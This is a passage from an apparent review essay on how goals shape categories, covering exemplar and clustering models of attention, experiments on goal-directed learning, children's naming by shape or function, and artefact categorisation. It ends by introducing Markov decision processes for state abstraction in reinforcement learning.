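Kim and Murphy (2011) addressed the question directly, and their results are the main evidence against using ideals to explain typicality. *Typicality* (Dieciuc and Folstein, 2018) describes one result in which asking people to adopt different perspectives changed which items they judged ideal but not which they judged typical. This is close to the test the boundary claim needs, because people's point of view changed while their knowledge stayed the same. It also shows that a category may have no single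 ideal. A smoker and a tobacco company may want different things from a cigarette, but they could agree on what a typical one is like.

Kim and Murphy found no sign that people treat ideal members as representative, even in categories based on a goal. This conflicts with Barsalou (1985) and Voorspoels and colleagues (2013), who found that members of goal-derived categories become more typical as they approach the ideal. Part of the conflict may come from confusing two predictions. The first is that, among the foods people actually eat on a diet, those with fewer calories are more typical, which may well be true. The second is that a food with no calories would be the most typical, which doesn't follow, because such foods are rare and odd in other ways. Barsalou's correlations support the first, and Kim and Murphy's doubts apply most strongly to the second.

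Dieciuc and Folstein try to reconcile the two sides by separating what people store from what they retrieve. Long-term memory holds correlated features, which give stable ratings when someone simply sees the word "bird". A particular task draws on part of this knowledge and can produce a different order. In their example, trees and bushes are normally more alike than trees and cars, but someone who needs a heavy object to tie a rope to will group the tree with the car.

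Their best evidence for the stable part comes from semantic dementia, a disease in which people gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. Patients lose the unusual cases first. They may refuse to call a penguin a bird but accept a butterfly as one. When asked to draw animals from memory, some have drawn a rhinoceros without a horn and a duck with four legs. Giving a duck four legs serves no apparent goal, but it matches the number of legs that most familiar animals have.

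This division makes sense of most of the findings, but it brings the effect of goals on everyday categories closer to the selection claim. If the goal affects only what a person retrieves for the rope, their concept of a tree hasn't changed. The experts are the possible exception, because their only task was to rate the trees. Kim and Murphy's participants adopted a perspective for one experiment, whereas a landscaper has had the same goals for years. Pursuing those goals for years might change the stored concept, but so might the knowledge a landscaper gains in that time.

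The boundary claim therefore has at best modest support for a category like "tree", and that support concerns which members are the best examples. The evidence on membership itself goes against the claim. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006), whose study Dieciuc and Folstein also review, told people to adopt perspectives that should have changed how they sorted things. For most categories, typicality ratings that people had given without any context still predicted the sorting just as well.

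## How goals direct attention and change what is learned

The landscapers and botanists had learned about trees long before anyone tested them, so nobody could observe how their goals affected the learning. Experimenters can observe this by giving people unfamiliar things and assigning them a goal. They can then remove the goal and ask people to sort the things. The sorting can show whether the goal changed the concept people stored or only directed their attention temporarily.

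### Attention weights

Some features have to count for more than others if any two things are to be more alike than the rest. In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky gave an exact rule for how this could work, as part of an exemplar model. To compare two things, x and y, one takes the difference between them on each feature, multiplies it by that feature's attention weight w, and adds up the results. Similarity falls exponentially as this weighted distance grows:

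s = exp(−c Σ w|x − y|)

Identical things have a similarity of 1, and the constant c determines how quickly similarity drops as things become more different. The weights add up to 1, so attending more to one feature means attending less to the others.

Suppose c is 3 and there are three features, heat, light and holding water, each scored 1 or 0. The campfire gives heat and light but does not hold water. With equal weights of 1/3, it differs from the torch only in heat, so their similarity is exp(−1), or 0.37. It differs from the hot-water bottle in both light and holding water, so their similarity is exp(−2), or 0.14. If a cold person gives heat a weight of 0.8 and the other two features 0.1 each, the campfire becomes more similar to the hot-water bottle than to the torch. Its similarity to the torch falls to exp(−2.4), or 0.09, and its similarity to the hot-water bottle rises to exp(−0.6),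 or 0.55.

The table adds the blanket, and a third set of weights for someone who wants to see in the dark.

| Weights for heat, light and holding water | Campfire and torch | Campfire and hot-water bottle | Campfire and blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

These differences affect how a person classifies new things. Suppose someone remembers only a hot-water bottle that warmed them and a torch that did not, and then sees a campfire for the first time. In Nosofsky's model, the probability that they group the campfire with the bottle is its similarity to the bottle divided by its total similarity to both objects. This probability is 0.14/(0.14 + 0.37), or about 27 percent, with equal weights, and rises to about 86 percent when most of the weight is on heat.

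A model with adjustable weights can fit many results after the fact. In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky tried to limit this freedom by first measuring how often people confused 16 items with one another when identifying them individually. He used these confusions to set the distances between the items. The model then accurately predicted how people would classify the same items in four different tasks, but only when he assumed that attention changed the similarities from task to task.

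This is good evidence that a task can change how similar things seem. It does not show that the change lasts, because Nosofsky measured it while people were still doing the task. He also estimated the weights from people's answers, which does not explain how people arrive at those weights.

### Learning from errors

John Kruschke proposed in his ALCOVE model (1992) that people learn the weights from their mistakes. After each answer, the model changes every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error.

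A simplified version works as follows for the person who has never seen a campfire. The remembered bottle counts in favour of "this will warm me" and the torch counts against it, each in proportion to its similarity to the campfire. With equal weights the total is 0.14 − 0.37 = −0.23, so the person does not expect any warmth. The campfire does warm them. If the total should have been 1, the error is 1.23, and the person makes two kinds of adjustment:

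1. Heat distinguishes the campfire from the torch, so a higher weight on heat would have made the torch count for less. With a learning rate of 0.1, this weight rises from 0.33 to 0.47.
2. Light and holding water distinguish the campfire from the bottle, so lower weights on these would have made the bottle count for more. Each falls from 0.33 to 0.28.

The weights in this version don't have to add up to 1. After one more campfire and another adjustment, the campfire is more similar to the bottle (0.26) than to the torch (0.19), so the person now expects warmth.

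A person who uses objects to keep warm never has to decide that heat matters. Their goal affects their attention weights by determining what counts as an error, so someone who used the same objects to see in the dark would make different errors and learn different weights. This partly explains where the weights come from without assuming the category in advance, since a cold person can feel whether something has warmed them. In most laboratory experiments, however, the feedback is the category's name, and the experimenter has already decided which items it covers.

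Errors can also change what people think a category's average member is like. Davis and Love (2008), in *How Goals Shape Category Acquisition*, taught students four categories of rectangle that differed in height and in the position of a vertical line. The averages of neighbouring categories were 6 millimetres apart on each feature. Some students only had to choose between categories that differed in height, and others only between categories that differed in the line's position. Afterwards, all the students adjusted a rectangle on a screen until it looked like the average member of each category.

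Students placed the average 1.7 millimetres too far from the competing category on the feature they had needed, and 0.7 millimetres too close on the other feature. They also rated extreme rectangles as more typical, and this effect was about six times as strong on the feature they had needed. Davis and Love explain the exaggeration with a simple model. When a rectangle looks too much like a member of the wrong category, the learner reduces the error by moving that category's stored average away from the rectangle.

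All the students learned the same four categories and answered the same questions after the learning task, so the task changed what they remembered, not only where they looked. The model did not predict the opposite shift on the unneeded feature, which Davis and Love attribute to a known tendency to remember things as closer to the overall average. The goals were also very limited, since students only had to tell one set of rectangles from another.

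### Storing a new group when a prediction fails

In the models so far, the learner already has a set of categories or remembered examples to adjust. Love, Medin and Gureckis, in *SUSTAIN*, describe a model that also decides how many groups to store. SUSTAIN represents what a person has learned as clusters, each of which summarises some similar items. It works in these steps:

1. The model starts with a single cluster, centred on the first item.
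2. When a new item arrives, the clusters compete, and the one most similar to it wins.
3. The winning cluster predicts whatever the task asks for, such as the item's category.
4. If the prediction is right, the cluster's centre moves a little towards the item.
5. If the prediction is wrong, the model adds a new cluster centred on the item.

For example, a learner may have one cluster for small birds and another for four-legged mammals. A bat is small and has wings, so the learner predicts that it is a bird. When told that it is a mammal, the learner stores a separate cluster for bats and correctly predicts that the next bat is a mammal.

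In SUSTAIN, unlike in ALCOVE, a feature gains attention when the items in a cluster agree on it, and errors affect attention only indirectly, by changing which clusters exist.

The number of clusters SUSTAIN forms depends on the task, as a classic set of six problems shows. Each problem divides the same eight items into two categories of four. The items vary in shape, size and colour, with two possible values for each. In the easiest problem, one feature decides the category, so all the triangles might go together, and SUSTAIN usually forms two clusters. In the next, two features decide it jointly. Black triangles and white squares might form one category, and white triangles and black squares the other, which usually takes four clusters. Three further problems mostly follow a rule with exceptions and usually take six. The last has no useful regularity, so the model stores all eight items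 separately. People find the problems harder in the same order.

The items are identical in all six problems, so the number of stored groups depends on what the learner has to predict. It also depends on the order in which the items happen to appear. With a favourable order, the model occasionally solves one of the six-cluster problems with only two clusters. Two learners with the same goal and the same items could therefore form different groups.

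Love and colleagues also compare two learning tasks that both give people the full description of an item by the end of each trial. In classification learning, a person sees an item's features, guesses its category and then hears the answer. In inference learning, they know the category and guess a missing feature. People who learn by classification focus on the features that distinguish the categories, whereas people who learn by inference focus on what each category's members are typically like. SUSTAIN reproduces this difference because the two tasks lead to different failed predictions, and so to different clusters. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho write in *Concepts and Categorization* that people who try to make a category useful for inference also create different categories from people who try to make coherent groups.

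These results help answer the earlier worry that every useful category is goal-derived if wanting to predict things counts as a goal. Wanting to predict one particular feature can have testable effects, even though wanting to predict in general may explain very little. By contrast, John Anderson's rational model of categorisation (1991) always groups items by their statistical structure, and Love and colleagues point out that it would form the same clusters whichever question the learner had to answer.

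Even without an outside question or feedback, SUSTAIN adds a cluster whenever an item is too unlike every existing one. In a 2005 article, Love argues that the environment and the learner's goals jointly shape categories, because learning means discovering structures in the world that support those goals. This seems right for SUSTAIN, where the items come in bundles of correlated features and the task affects how finely the model divides them. Love's claim is weaker than the claim that goals alone shape categories, since some clusters would form without any particular goal.

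### Features the learner has not picked out

The blanket and the dog have the same values on all three features, so their similarity is 1 whatever attention weights the agent uses. To tell them apart, the agent would need another feature, such as whether something has to be fed.

SUSTAIN has the same limitation, even in one of its successes. Medin and two colleagues found in 1983 that people needed an average of 7.1 rounds to learn a separate first name for each of nine photographed women, but 9.7 rounds to learn which of two surnames each woman had. This is surprising because nine names should be harder to learn than two. SUSTAIN can explain it if each face is distinctive enough to be easy to remember individually but hard to group with others. Love and colleagues represented this distinctiveness by giving every photograph an extra feature with a unique value, which stood for details such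 as the shape of the nose. That assumption is reasonable, but the modellers supplied the feature rather than SUSTAIN discovering it.

People do seem to discover features. Chin-Parker and Birdwhistell cite a 1997 study by Philippe Schyns and Luc Rodet, who asked people to categorise pictures of "Martian cells". The parts people came to see in the cells depended on which classifications they had already learned. So a task can affect which features are available to weight, though none of the models above explains how.

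Knowledge also affects how people combine features. In a 1991 study by Michael Pazzani, people learned to sort pictures of someone with a balloon. When the categories were called "alpha" and "not alpha", people learned the rule "the balloon is small and yellow" more easily than the rule "the person is an adult or the balloon is stretched". When they had to judge whether the balloon would inflate, the second rule was easier, because they already knew that adults blow harder and that stretching a balloon helps. The goal helped because it led people to use what they knew about balloons, so someone who had never seen one would presumably not have benefited.

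### Learning about things by using them

In all these experiments except Pazzani's, people were trying to learn names or categories, which people rarely set out to do outside a laboratory. Someone who gathers firewood wants a fire and learns about wood as a by-product. Arthur Markman and Brian Ross argued in a 2003 review, *Category Use and Category Learning*, that researchers had studied classification too much in isolation from the other things people do with categories.

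Ross had already shown that how people use a category can affect how they later classify. In his 1997 experiments, people diagnosed imaginary patients from their symptoms and then chose treatments. The symptoms that mattered for treatment later counted for more in diagnosis, though at first they had predicted the disease no better than other symptoms. In 1999 he found similar effects when people learned the treatments only after they had learned to diagnose, which suggests that a new use can alter a category people already have.

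Chin-Parker and Birdwhistell went further and removed the explicit categories. They built eight "flux capacitor boards", which were real boards with old electronic parts attached and nine metal posts in three sets of three. The boards came in two types, which differed in three ways:

- On one type, each set had one post with a cap and a drilled hole, and two open posts. On the other, each set had two capped posts and one open one.
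- On one type, the electronic parts stood so that a rigid connector had to pass between them to reach the posts. On the other, it had to go around them.
- Each type had its own conspicuous part in one corner, a piece of computer memory or a stack of silver clips, which had no effect on any connector.

The researchers randomly assigned 57 people to three groups. One group attached flexible wire connectors, which either slipped over an open post or went into a drilled hole, so only the posts mattered. Another attached rigid aluminium connectors, for which only the layout of the parts mattered. Nobody told these two groups that there were different types of board. The third group attached nothing and learned to classify each board as "positive flux" or "negative flux". Everyone worked through the eight boards twice.

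Afterwards, all three groups looked at photographs of pairs of new boards and judged whether the boards in each pair were the same type. In half the pairs, the posts suggested one answer and the layout suggested the other. The table shows how often each group answered "same".

| Group | Posts and layout match | Neither matches | Only posts match | Only layout matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible connectors | 94% | 1% | 90% | 4% |
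| Rigid connectors | 86% | 11% | 15% | 86% |
| Classification | 83% | 19% | 46% | 36% |

When the two connector groups sorted photographs of eight more boards into two piles, almost everyone used the feature that had mattered for their own task. In the flexible group, 17 of 18 people sorted by the posts, and in the rigid group, 18 of 19 sorted by the layout. In the classification group, 5 people sorted by layout, 4 by posts and 9 in another way, but the researchers had accidentally not told this group to make two piles.

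In a final test, people rated how good an example of its type each new board was. The flexible and rigid groups each gave low ratings to boards that their own connectors would not have fitted, but did not lower their ratings when only the other group's connectors would not have fitted. The classification group gave lower ratings when the conspicuous corner part was missing. Neither connector group reliably did so, although that part had been a perfect guide to the type.

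This experiment is close to the test that the learning claim needs, because participants were randomly assigned their goals and nobody had connectors to attach when answering. The effect was very large. Chin-Parker (2010) had already reported this experiment in *(Category) Learning by Doing*, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

Both connector tasks, however, divided the eight original boards in the same way, so the goals changed the feature people used but not which of those boards belonged together. This difference showed only on new boards where the posts and the layout varied separately. Likewise, one would need a bucket or a cracked bottle to tell whether someone had learned "can carry water" or "is bottle-shaped".

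It is also unclear whether people formed categories while they worked. Chin-Parker and Birdwhistell mention that many participants did not seem to notice the two types of board until the experimenter pointed them out. Chin-Parker argues that they had at least the foundation of a category, because recognising the type of board helped them place the connectors. Another possibility is that they had only acquired a habit of looking at the posts or the layout, and made up the categories when asked. Participants retained something from the task in either case, but a habit of attention is less than a stored concept.

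### Whether attention is enough

Chin-Parker and Birdwhistell think that a goal directs attention and also organises what people learn, so that a feature becomes central to a concept because of its role in reaching the goal. They tested this with 30 new participants, who all attached flexible connectors. For half, the right connector for the middle posts depended on which posts had caps, as before. The other half had a single middle connector that fitted every board. Both groups had to look at the middle posts to attach anything to them.

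People then rated boards with some posts altered. Those who had the single middle connector were more forgiving of changes to the middle posts than to the outer ones. The others tended slightly to be more forgiving of changes to the outer posts.

Chin-Parker and Brown (2019), in *Task Goals Structure Conceptual Acquisition*, tested the same idea with 67 people and 3D-printed plastic keys. A key's head had to fit a sliding frame on one of two boards. The person then pushed a tool through the hole in the key to press a button that turned on some lights. For one group, the shape of the hole determined which of two tools would fit. For the other, either tool fitted every key. The researchers then taught both groups names for the two types of key. Both groups learned the names with about 95 percent accuracy.

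People who had needed the shape of the hole to choose a tool gave keys with the wrong shape of hole an average rating of 35 on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who had not needed it gave them 51. Both groups rated the original keys at about 85. In a final task, 42 people sorted miniature keys into two piles. About two thirds of those who had needed the shape of the hole sorted by it, and about two thirds of the others sorted by the head.

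These experiments show that looking at a part of an object is not enough to make it important. They do not refute the view that goals work through attention, because Nosofsky's rule gives weights to features, not places. Someone who uses one connector for every board has to find the middle posts but has no reason to notice which have caps. Chin-Parker and Birdwhistell acknowledge that people may not have stored this detail, and that choosing between connectors may have taken more effort. The keys raise a similar problem, because people who had to choose a tool spent an average of 221 seconds on the first eight keys, compared with 162 seconds for the others, and so had longer to learn the shapes. The difference in ratings was also only just statistically reliable.

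Benjamin Jee and Jennifer Wiley (2007), whose work Chin-Parker and Birdwhistell summarise, provide better evidence that handling things is not enough. People learned about imaginary creatures to find out either their nutritional value or how they avoided predators. They grouped the creatures by appearance at first, but later by whatever was relevant to their goal. People who dealt with the creatures without a clear goal did not show the same shift. This result does not decide between the two views either, since those people may have spread their attention more widely.

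### Brain imaging

Brain scans can show changes in attention while they happen. In 2013 Tolga Çukur and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, to scan viewers as they searched film clips for people in some sessions and for vehicles in others. They estimated which kinds of object and action each small region of the brain responded to during each type of search.

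Many brain regions, including some well beyond the early visual areas, shifted their responses towards whatever the viewer was looking for. Responses to things related to the target also became more distinct from one another, while responses to unrelated things became less distinct. The shift appeared even in clips without a target, so it was not just a reaction to finding one. In 2022 Mo Shahdloo and colleagues, including Çukur, reported similar shifts when people searched films for kinds of action, such as communicating or moving about.

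This resembles Nosofsky's rule, which stretches some differences and shrinks others to suit the task. But when the same viewers switched from one search to the other, their brain responses switched too, and nobody would conclude that they had a new concept of a vehicle each time. These studies therefore support the selection claim, and they show that goals affect visual processing at a deep level.

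Michael Mack, Bradley Love and Alison Preston (2016) came closer to studying concepts as people learn them. Their participants learned to sort a set of drawn insects by one rule, then by another that required attention to different features. In part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, patterns of activity changed with the rule, and insects that the SUSTAIN model grouped together under the current rule produced similar patterns.

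The hippocampus is a plausible place to look for stored concepts, so this suggests that a goal can reorganise what people have learned as well as what they notice, and that the new organisation may last only until the next goal. The people who handled the boards and the keys answered questions within the same session, with no competing goal in between. Chin-Parker and Birdwhistell expect that a new goal would have changed what participants had learned, but their experiments did not test this. A direct test would have people attach flexible connectors one week and rigid ones the next, then ask them a month later which boards belong together.

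## Whether categories follow function or appearance

People who had attached connectors to the boards later sorted new boards by the features that had mattered for their own connectors. Developmental psychologists had disagreed since the 1970s about whether children also learn their first words by function. A child who learns "ball" might connect it with throwing and rolling, or with being round.

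In 1973 Eve Clark proposed that children base their first word meanings on what they perceive, especially shape. She had reviewed diaries in which parents recorded how their children used words. Children often apply a word too widely, and in many of the recorded mistakes the new object looked like the one they had learned the word for.

Katherine Nelson argued in 1974 that a child's concept has a functional core, consisting of what a thing does and what the child can do with it. A child first understands a ball by playing at throwing and rolling it, and then notices that balls are round, which helps in recognising new ones. Her evidence was that children's earliest words tend to name things that they can act on, or that move and change. In *Concept, Word and Meaning in Brief Historical Context* (2008), Nelson replied to the many readers who thought she was denying that appearance matters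 at all. She said her account had always included both, with function supplying the meaning and appearance guiding recognition.

The two views are hard to tell apart because shape and function usually go together. Round things usually roll, so a child who recognises balls by their shape will call the same things "ball" whether the core of the concept is rolling or roundness. Researchers therefore began to build objects whose shape did not indicate their function.

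### New names for new objects

In *A Study of Early Word Meaning Using Artificial Objects*, Gentner (1978) used two machines. The "jiggy" was a box with an orange face and a lever that moved its eyes and nose. The "zimbo" was a converted gumball machine with a similar lever that released jellybeans. Once children had played with both and learned their names, Gentner showed them a third machine, which looked almost exactly like the jiggy but gave out jellybeans, and asked what it was.

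The 57 participants ranged from two-and-a-half-year-olds to adults. Children up to age five mostly called the new machine a jiggy, based on its form. Somewhat older children mostly went by its function, and the oldest group mostly went by form again. Gentner suggests that children in the middle group had just begun to understand mechanical functions and relied on them too much, just as children who have learned the past tense may say "digged".

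Function still mattered to the youngest children. They asked for the zimbo again and again and learned its name after one or two repetitions, while the jiggy's name took many more. Gentner concluded that function affects which words children learn, and form affects what they take the words to mean. The first half resembles the learning claim, applied to words. But Gentner used only one pair of machines, so something else about the zimbo might have made its name easier to remember.

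The best-known experiment suggesting that categories follow appearance was published by Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones in 1988. As Smith and Pereira describe it, they showed two- and three-year-olds an unfamiliar wooden object, said "This is a dax", and asked whether other objects that matched it in shape, size or texture were also daxes. Children extended the name to objects of the same shape, a tendency psychologists call the shape bias. Smith and Pereira also report that over 70 percent of the nouns a typical two-year-old knows are for objects similar in shape, so children may have learned from their first nouns to use shape when extending new ones.

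The dax experiment is not evidence against Nelson's theory, because nobody told the children what a dax was for. Nelson also thought that children use appearance to recognise new members of a category.

In *Naming in young children*, Smith, Jones and Landau (1996) supplied the missing information. They made four objects, each with small parts attached to a larger base. The "warb", for example, was a chicken-wire cylinder with three metal clips. They demonstrated one of two functions, based either on the parts (the clips could hold pens) or on the base (children could look through the cylinder like a telescope). The children then tried the function themselves.

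The test objects included one with the same base as the first object but different parts, and one with the same parts on a different base. Twelve three-year-olds heard the first object's name and said whether each test object was also, for instance, a warb. Another twelve heard no name and said whether each test object was like the first one. The table shows how often the children said yes.

| Question | Function depended on | Same base | Same parts |
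|---|---|---|---|
| Is it like this one? | Base | 75% | 35% |
| Is it like this one? | Parts | 30% | 79% |
| Does it have the same name? | Base | 30% | 75% |
| Does it have the same name? | Parts | 23% | 88% |

The function reversed the children's judgements of likeness but had almost no effect on their naming. Children in the naming group clearly understood the functions. When the function depended on the base, they tried it out 90 percent of the time when they saw a test object with the right base, but they usually refused to give that object the name. College students followed the function in both tasks.

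Smith and colleagues attribute this to what they call dumb attentional processes. Children have so often heard phrases like "This is a..." while attending to certain features that the phrase now draws their attention to those features automatically. In terms of the models described earlier, hearing a name resets the attention weights without any reasoning about what the object is for. Another possible explanation is that three-year-olds believe small movable parts are what matters in a machine. To test this, the researchers mounted the same parts on much larger bases. A new group of three-year-olds then extended the names mainly to objects with the same base, and in a final experiment three-year-olds did so whichever function they had seen.

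These experiments are also relevant to the selection claim, because the likeness group and the naming group had seen the same objects and functions, but the question they had to answer changed which features counted. Children in the naming group even grouped one object in two ways, by refusing to call it a warb and then trying to look through it like a telescope. What a child will call something is therefore uncertain evidence about the child's concepts.

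### Functions that explain how a thing is built

Four years later, a different laboratory reported nearly the opposite result with younger children. In *Two-Year-Olds Will Name Artifacts by Their Functions*, Kemler Nelson, Russell and colleagues (2000) taught 112 two-year-olds names for unfamiliar objects with unfamiliar functions. The children extended the names to new objects that worked the same way, even when they had to discover the function themselves and even when every test object had some function.

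Age cannot explain the conflict, since the two-year-olds were the ones who went by function. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that two- and three-year-olds rely on function only if someone demonstrates and explains it, or if they can handle the objects. Such experience may be necessary, but it can't be sufficient, because the children who learned about warbs also saw a demonstration and handled the objects.

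The more important difference seems to be how well the function fits the object. Kemler Nelson and colleagues designed objects whose function followed simply from a structure that children could see. The warb's functions fit it much more loosely. Holding pens explains the clips but not the chicken-wire cylinder behind them, and use as a telescope doesn't explain the clips. Another object in that study doubled as a seat for a toy dog, and another served as a template for drawing.

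Comparing two laboratories can't isolate this difference, but *Young Children's Use Of Functional Information To Categorize Artifacts* (2000) tested it directly. It reports that four-year-olds more often extended a name by function when the function gave a plausible reason for the object's visible structure, and also when they answered slowly. This fits a compromise in which quick answers depend on automatic attention, as Smith and colleagues propose, and children who stop to think can take function into account.

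The three-year-olds used the loosely fitting functions to judge likeness, so they can't have found them meaningless. Perhaps they understood that someone could put pens in a warb but saw no reason to think that a warb was for holding pens. If so, a name would depend on what seems to explain the whole object, not on just any use that someone demonstrates.

Truxaw and colleagues (2006) describe an argument by Gil Diesendruck and others that children attend to an artefact's shape because a specific shape is a sign that somebody designed it for a specific purpose. If so, shape and function often don't conflict. The argument would explain why children follow shape when they have no other information, but it explains less well why the youngest children in Gentner's study called the new machine a jiggy after watching it produce jellybeans.

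Other evidence points to a mixture. *The role of the structure of parts* (2006) found that even young children extended a new name to objects with a working part but not to those that would not work, though overall resemblance constrained their answers more than it did adults'. In *When Children Ask, "What Is It?"* (2004), Kemler Nelson, Egan and Holt gave two-, three- and four-year-olds who asked that question either the object's name or its function. Children who heard the name tended to ask more questions, while those who heard the function seemed satisfied.

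The shape bias doesn't seem to be fixed. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues found that infants can learn to extend nouns by function if someone teaches them to. This result fits better with the idea that children learn the bias from their first words than with the idea that it is inborn, though teaching might also override an inborn bias.

### Adults' judgements of similarity and membership

Adults can place an object in a category other than the one it most resembles. In 1989 Lance Rips asked people to imagine a round object halfway in size between a large US quarter and a small pizza. People said it was more similar to the quarter but more likely to be a pizza. They presumably knew that pizzas come in many sizes, whereas the US Mint makes all quarters the same size.

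Rips found the same split with descriptions of artefacts. When an object looked like an umbrella but its designer had meant it as a lampshade, people judged it more similar to an umbrella, though more likely to be a lampshade. Goldstone and colleagues cite similar work on animals by Rips and by Frank Keil, in which people heard about an animal that looked exactly like a raccoon but had the internal organs, parents and offspring of a skunk. People often classified it as a skunk.

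The difference between judgments of membership and similarity may be less general than it first appeared. When Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment with the quarter and the pizza in 1994, the two judgments differed only when people had to think aloud. Like the four-year-olds who answered slowly, people seem to rely less on resemblance when they reason about their answer.

A defender of the similarity account could also say that people weight the skunk's parents more heavily than its stripes, but as the ugly duckling theorem showed, unrestricted weights can fit any answer. Rips's results are a problem for the claim that one fixed measure of similarity determines membership. But they offer little support to the goal account, because the participants had no goals involving the objects they classified. Their knowledge of coins, animals and designers overrode resemblance.

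Malt and Johnson (1989), in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, tested whether function decides what an artefact is, as the umbrella example might suggest. They used 12 everyday categories, including boats, couches and sweaters, and first asked people to describe what each kind of thing does in enough detail to distinguish it from similar kinds.

To test whether having a category's usual function is enough to belong to it, the researchers kept the function and changed the appearance. One description was of a rubber object worn over a shirt for extra warmth, with buckles across the back and sleeves ending in gloves. Forty people rated whether each object belonged to the category, from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely). Ordinary descriptions averaged 6.58 and the strange ones 4.35. Five of the 12 strange objects fell below the midpoint of 4, so having the right function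 was not always enough.

Another experiment tested whether an object needs its normal function to belong to a category, by keeping the appearance the same and changing the function. For example, every version of the boat was wedge-shaped, with a sail, an anchor and wooden sides, but one version held dangerous criminals offshore and another gathered sea plants and animals under sterile conditions and could never carry anyone. The 56 participants gave an average rating of 6.54 to objects with the normal function, 5.17 to those with a related function and 4.67 to those with a bizarre one. When the description ruled out the normal function, the average was still 4.14, and 7 of the 12 objects were rated above the midpoint of the scale.

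Malt and Johnson answer the objection that "carrying people over water" defines a boat's function too narrowly by arguing that a broader definition, such as holding things up on water, would also cover rafts and life preservers. Broad categories are even harder to define by function. Defining a vehicle as anything that moves people from place to place with little effort on their part would include escalators, while requiring an engine would exclude horse-drawn sleighs.

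In a 1992 article, Malt and Johnson again found that function was neither necessary nor sufficient for category membership. This is a convincing argument against a strict definition. But average ratings of 4.14 and 4.35 are close to "can't decide", and changing either the function or the appearance lowered the ratings. The results suggest that both matter and that neither alone determines the category.

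Paul Bloom proposed in 1996 that something is a boat because its maker intended to make one, and that its looks and uses are only evidence of this intention. The sampling vessel might then be a boat because nobody would give it a sail and an anchor by accident. This proposal handles many of the difficult cases, but it can't explain why people have the category "boat", because the intention to make a boat already contains the concept of a boat.

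### Names in three languages

In 1999 Barbara Malt, Steven Sloman and three colleagues compared names with judgements of similarity across languages. They showed photographs of 60 household containers to speakers of English in the United States, Spanish in Argentina and Mandarin in China. The most common names divided the containers into 7 groups in English, 15 in Spanish and 5 in Chinese. The smaller groups did not all fit inside the larger ones, so the languages differed in more than how finely they divided the set.

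Other speakers of the same languages sorted the photographs into piles by physical, functional or overall similarity. The three populations agreed much more closely on sorting than on naming. Speakers of two languages can therefore see the same similarities among bottles, jars and tubs and still group them differently by name.

People agreed about the objects' function and appearance but named them differently, so part of the difference in naming must come from something else, perhaps each language's history. This is a reason for caution in the whole debate, because most of the evidence for both the shape bias and the functional core consists of what people call things. A Spanish speaker and an English speaker who use different words for a jar may reason about it in much the same way.

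### Three senses of "function"

"Function" can mean what a thing's maker intended it to do or what it can do now. Both are easy to confuse with what the person classifying the thing wants from it. In Malt and Johnson's examples, a rubber garment "is used" for warmth, but a boat "is made" to carry people, so the descriptions don't all use the same sense of function.

A hot-water bottle can belong to different categories in different cases. Suppose someone in bed with a sprained knee wants something cold to rest on the knee.

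| | Hot-water bottle | Electric blanket | Bucket | Bag of frozen peas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its makers meant it to warm a bed | yes | yes | no | no |
| It can hold water now | yes | no | yes | no |
| It would cool the knee | yes, with cold water in it | no | no | yes |

The first row would stay the same if the electric blanket stopped working, because a fault does not change what its makers intended it to do. The second would change if the hot-water bottle split, even if nobody noticed. The third would change if the person's knee recovered and their feet got cold, even if the objects stayed the same, so only the third row is a goal-dependent category in the sense relevant here.

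The second sense can't determine a category by itself. A hot-water bottle can hold water, but it can also float, prop a door open or hide a letter, and each of these abilities groups it with different things. Something else has to determine which ability counts, just as something has to determine which of a thing's effects count in Dharmakīrti's account. That could be the classifier's goal, but it could also be the maker's intention or a local custom.

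Much of the evidence about artefacts favours the view that people categorise them by the function their maker intended. Casler and Kelemen (2005) describe studies in which five-year-olds considered an object that someone had made for stretching clothes but that people used every day to exercise a bad back. The children said that it was really for stretching clothes and that it belonged with laundry things, not gym equipment, although someone with a bad back would have had good reason to group it with the gym equipment.

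Researchers disagree about how early children begin to think about design. According to Casler and Kelemen (2007), children do not seem sensitive to it until late in the preschool years, and some estimates put this at six or seven. But *Two- And Three-Year-Olds Infer And Reason About Design Intentions* (2004) reports that children aged two to four, shown familiar kinds of objects that no longer worked, were more willing to give the usual name to those that were damaged than to those with added features that looked deliberate. None of the objects worked, so what they could do at that moment can't explain the difference.

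These results support a version of the function account, but they count against the idea that the classifier's current goal decides what an artefact is. Similarly, the youngest children in Gentner's study badly wanted jellybeans and had just received some from the new machine, but they still called it a jiggy. Barsalou's ideals should be interpreted with similar care, because a good example of a tool may be close to what its maker intended, what its user needs, or both.

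Unlike the experiments with flexible and rigid connectors, the studies of daxes, warbs and boats did not vary what people were trying to do with the objects, so they could not test whether people's goals affected classification.

A maker's intention is also a goal, and it may explain why hot-water bottles exist and why people first had a use for the category. But someone who sorts by the maker's intention need not share it. A museum cataloguer working in a heatwave would still put a hot-water bottle with the brass warming pans.

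## State abstraction: which situations a learning agent may treat as the same

Reinforcement learning researchers can specify an agent's goal exactly, unlike the goals of the participants in most of the experiments on function and appearance. The researchers define the goal as a numerical reward for each situation, and can then prove which situations the agent may treat as the same without getting less reward.

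### Situations, actions and rewards

The standard model is a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- States, each of which completely describes a situation the agent might be in.
- Actions, among which the agent chooses at each step.
- Transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state for every state and action.
- Rewards, one number for every state and action.

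"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. An optimal policy gives every state the highest value it can have. An optimal action value is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and follows an optimal policy afterwards.

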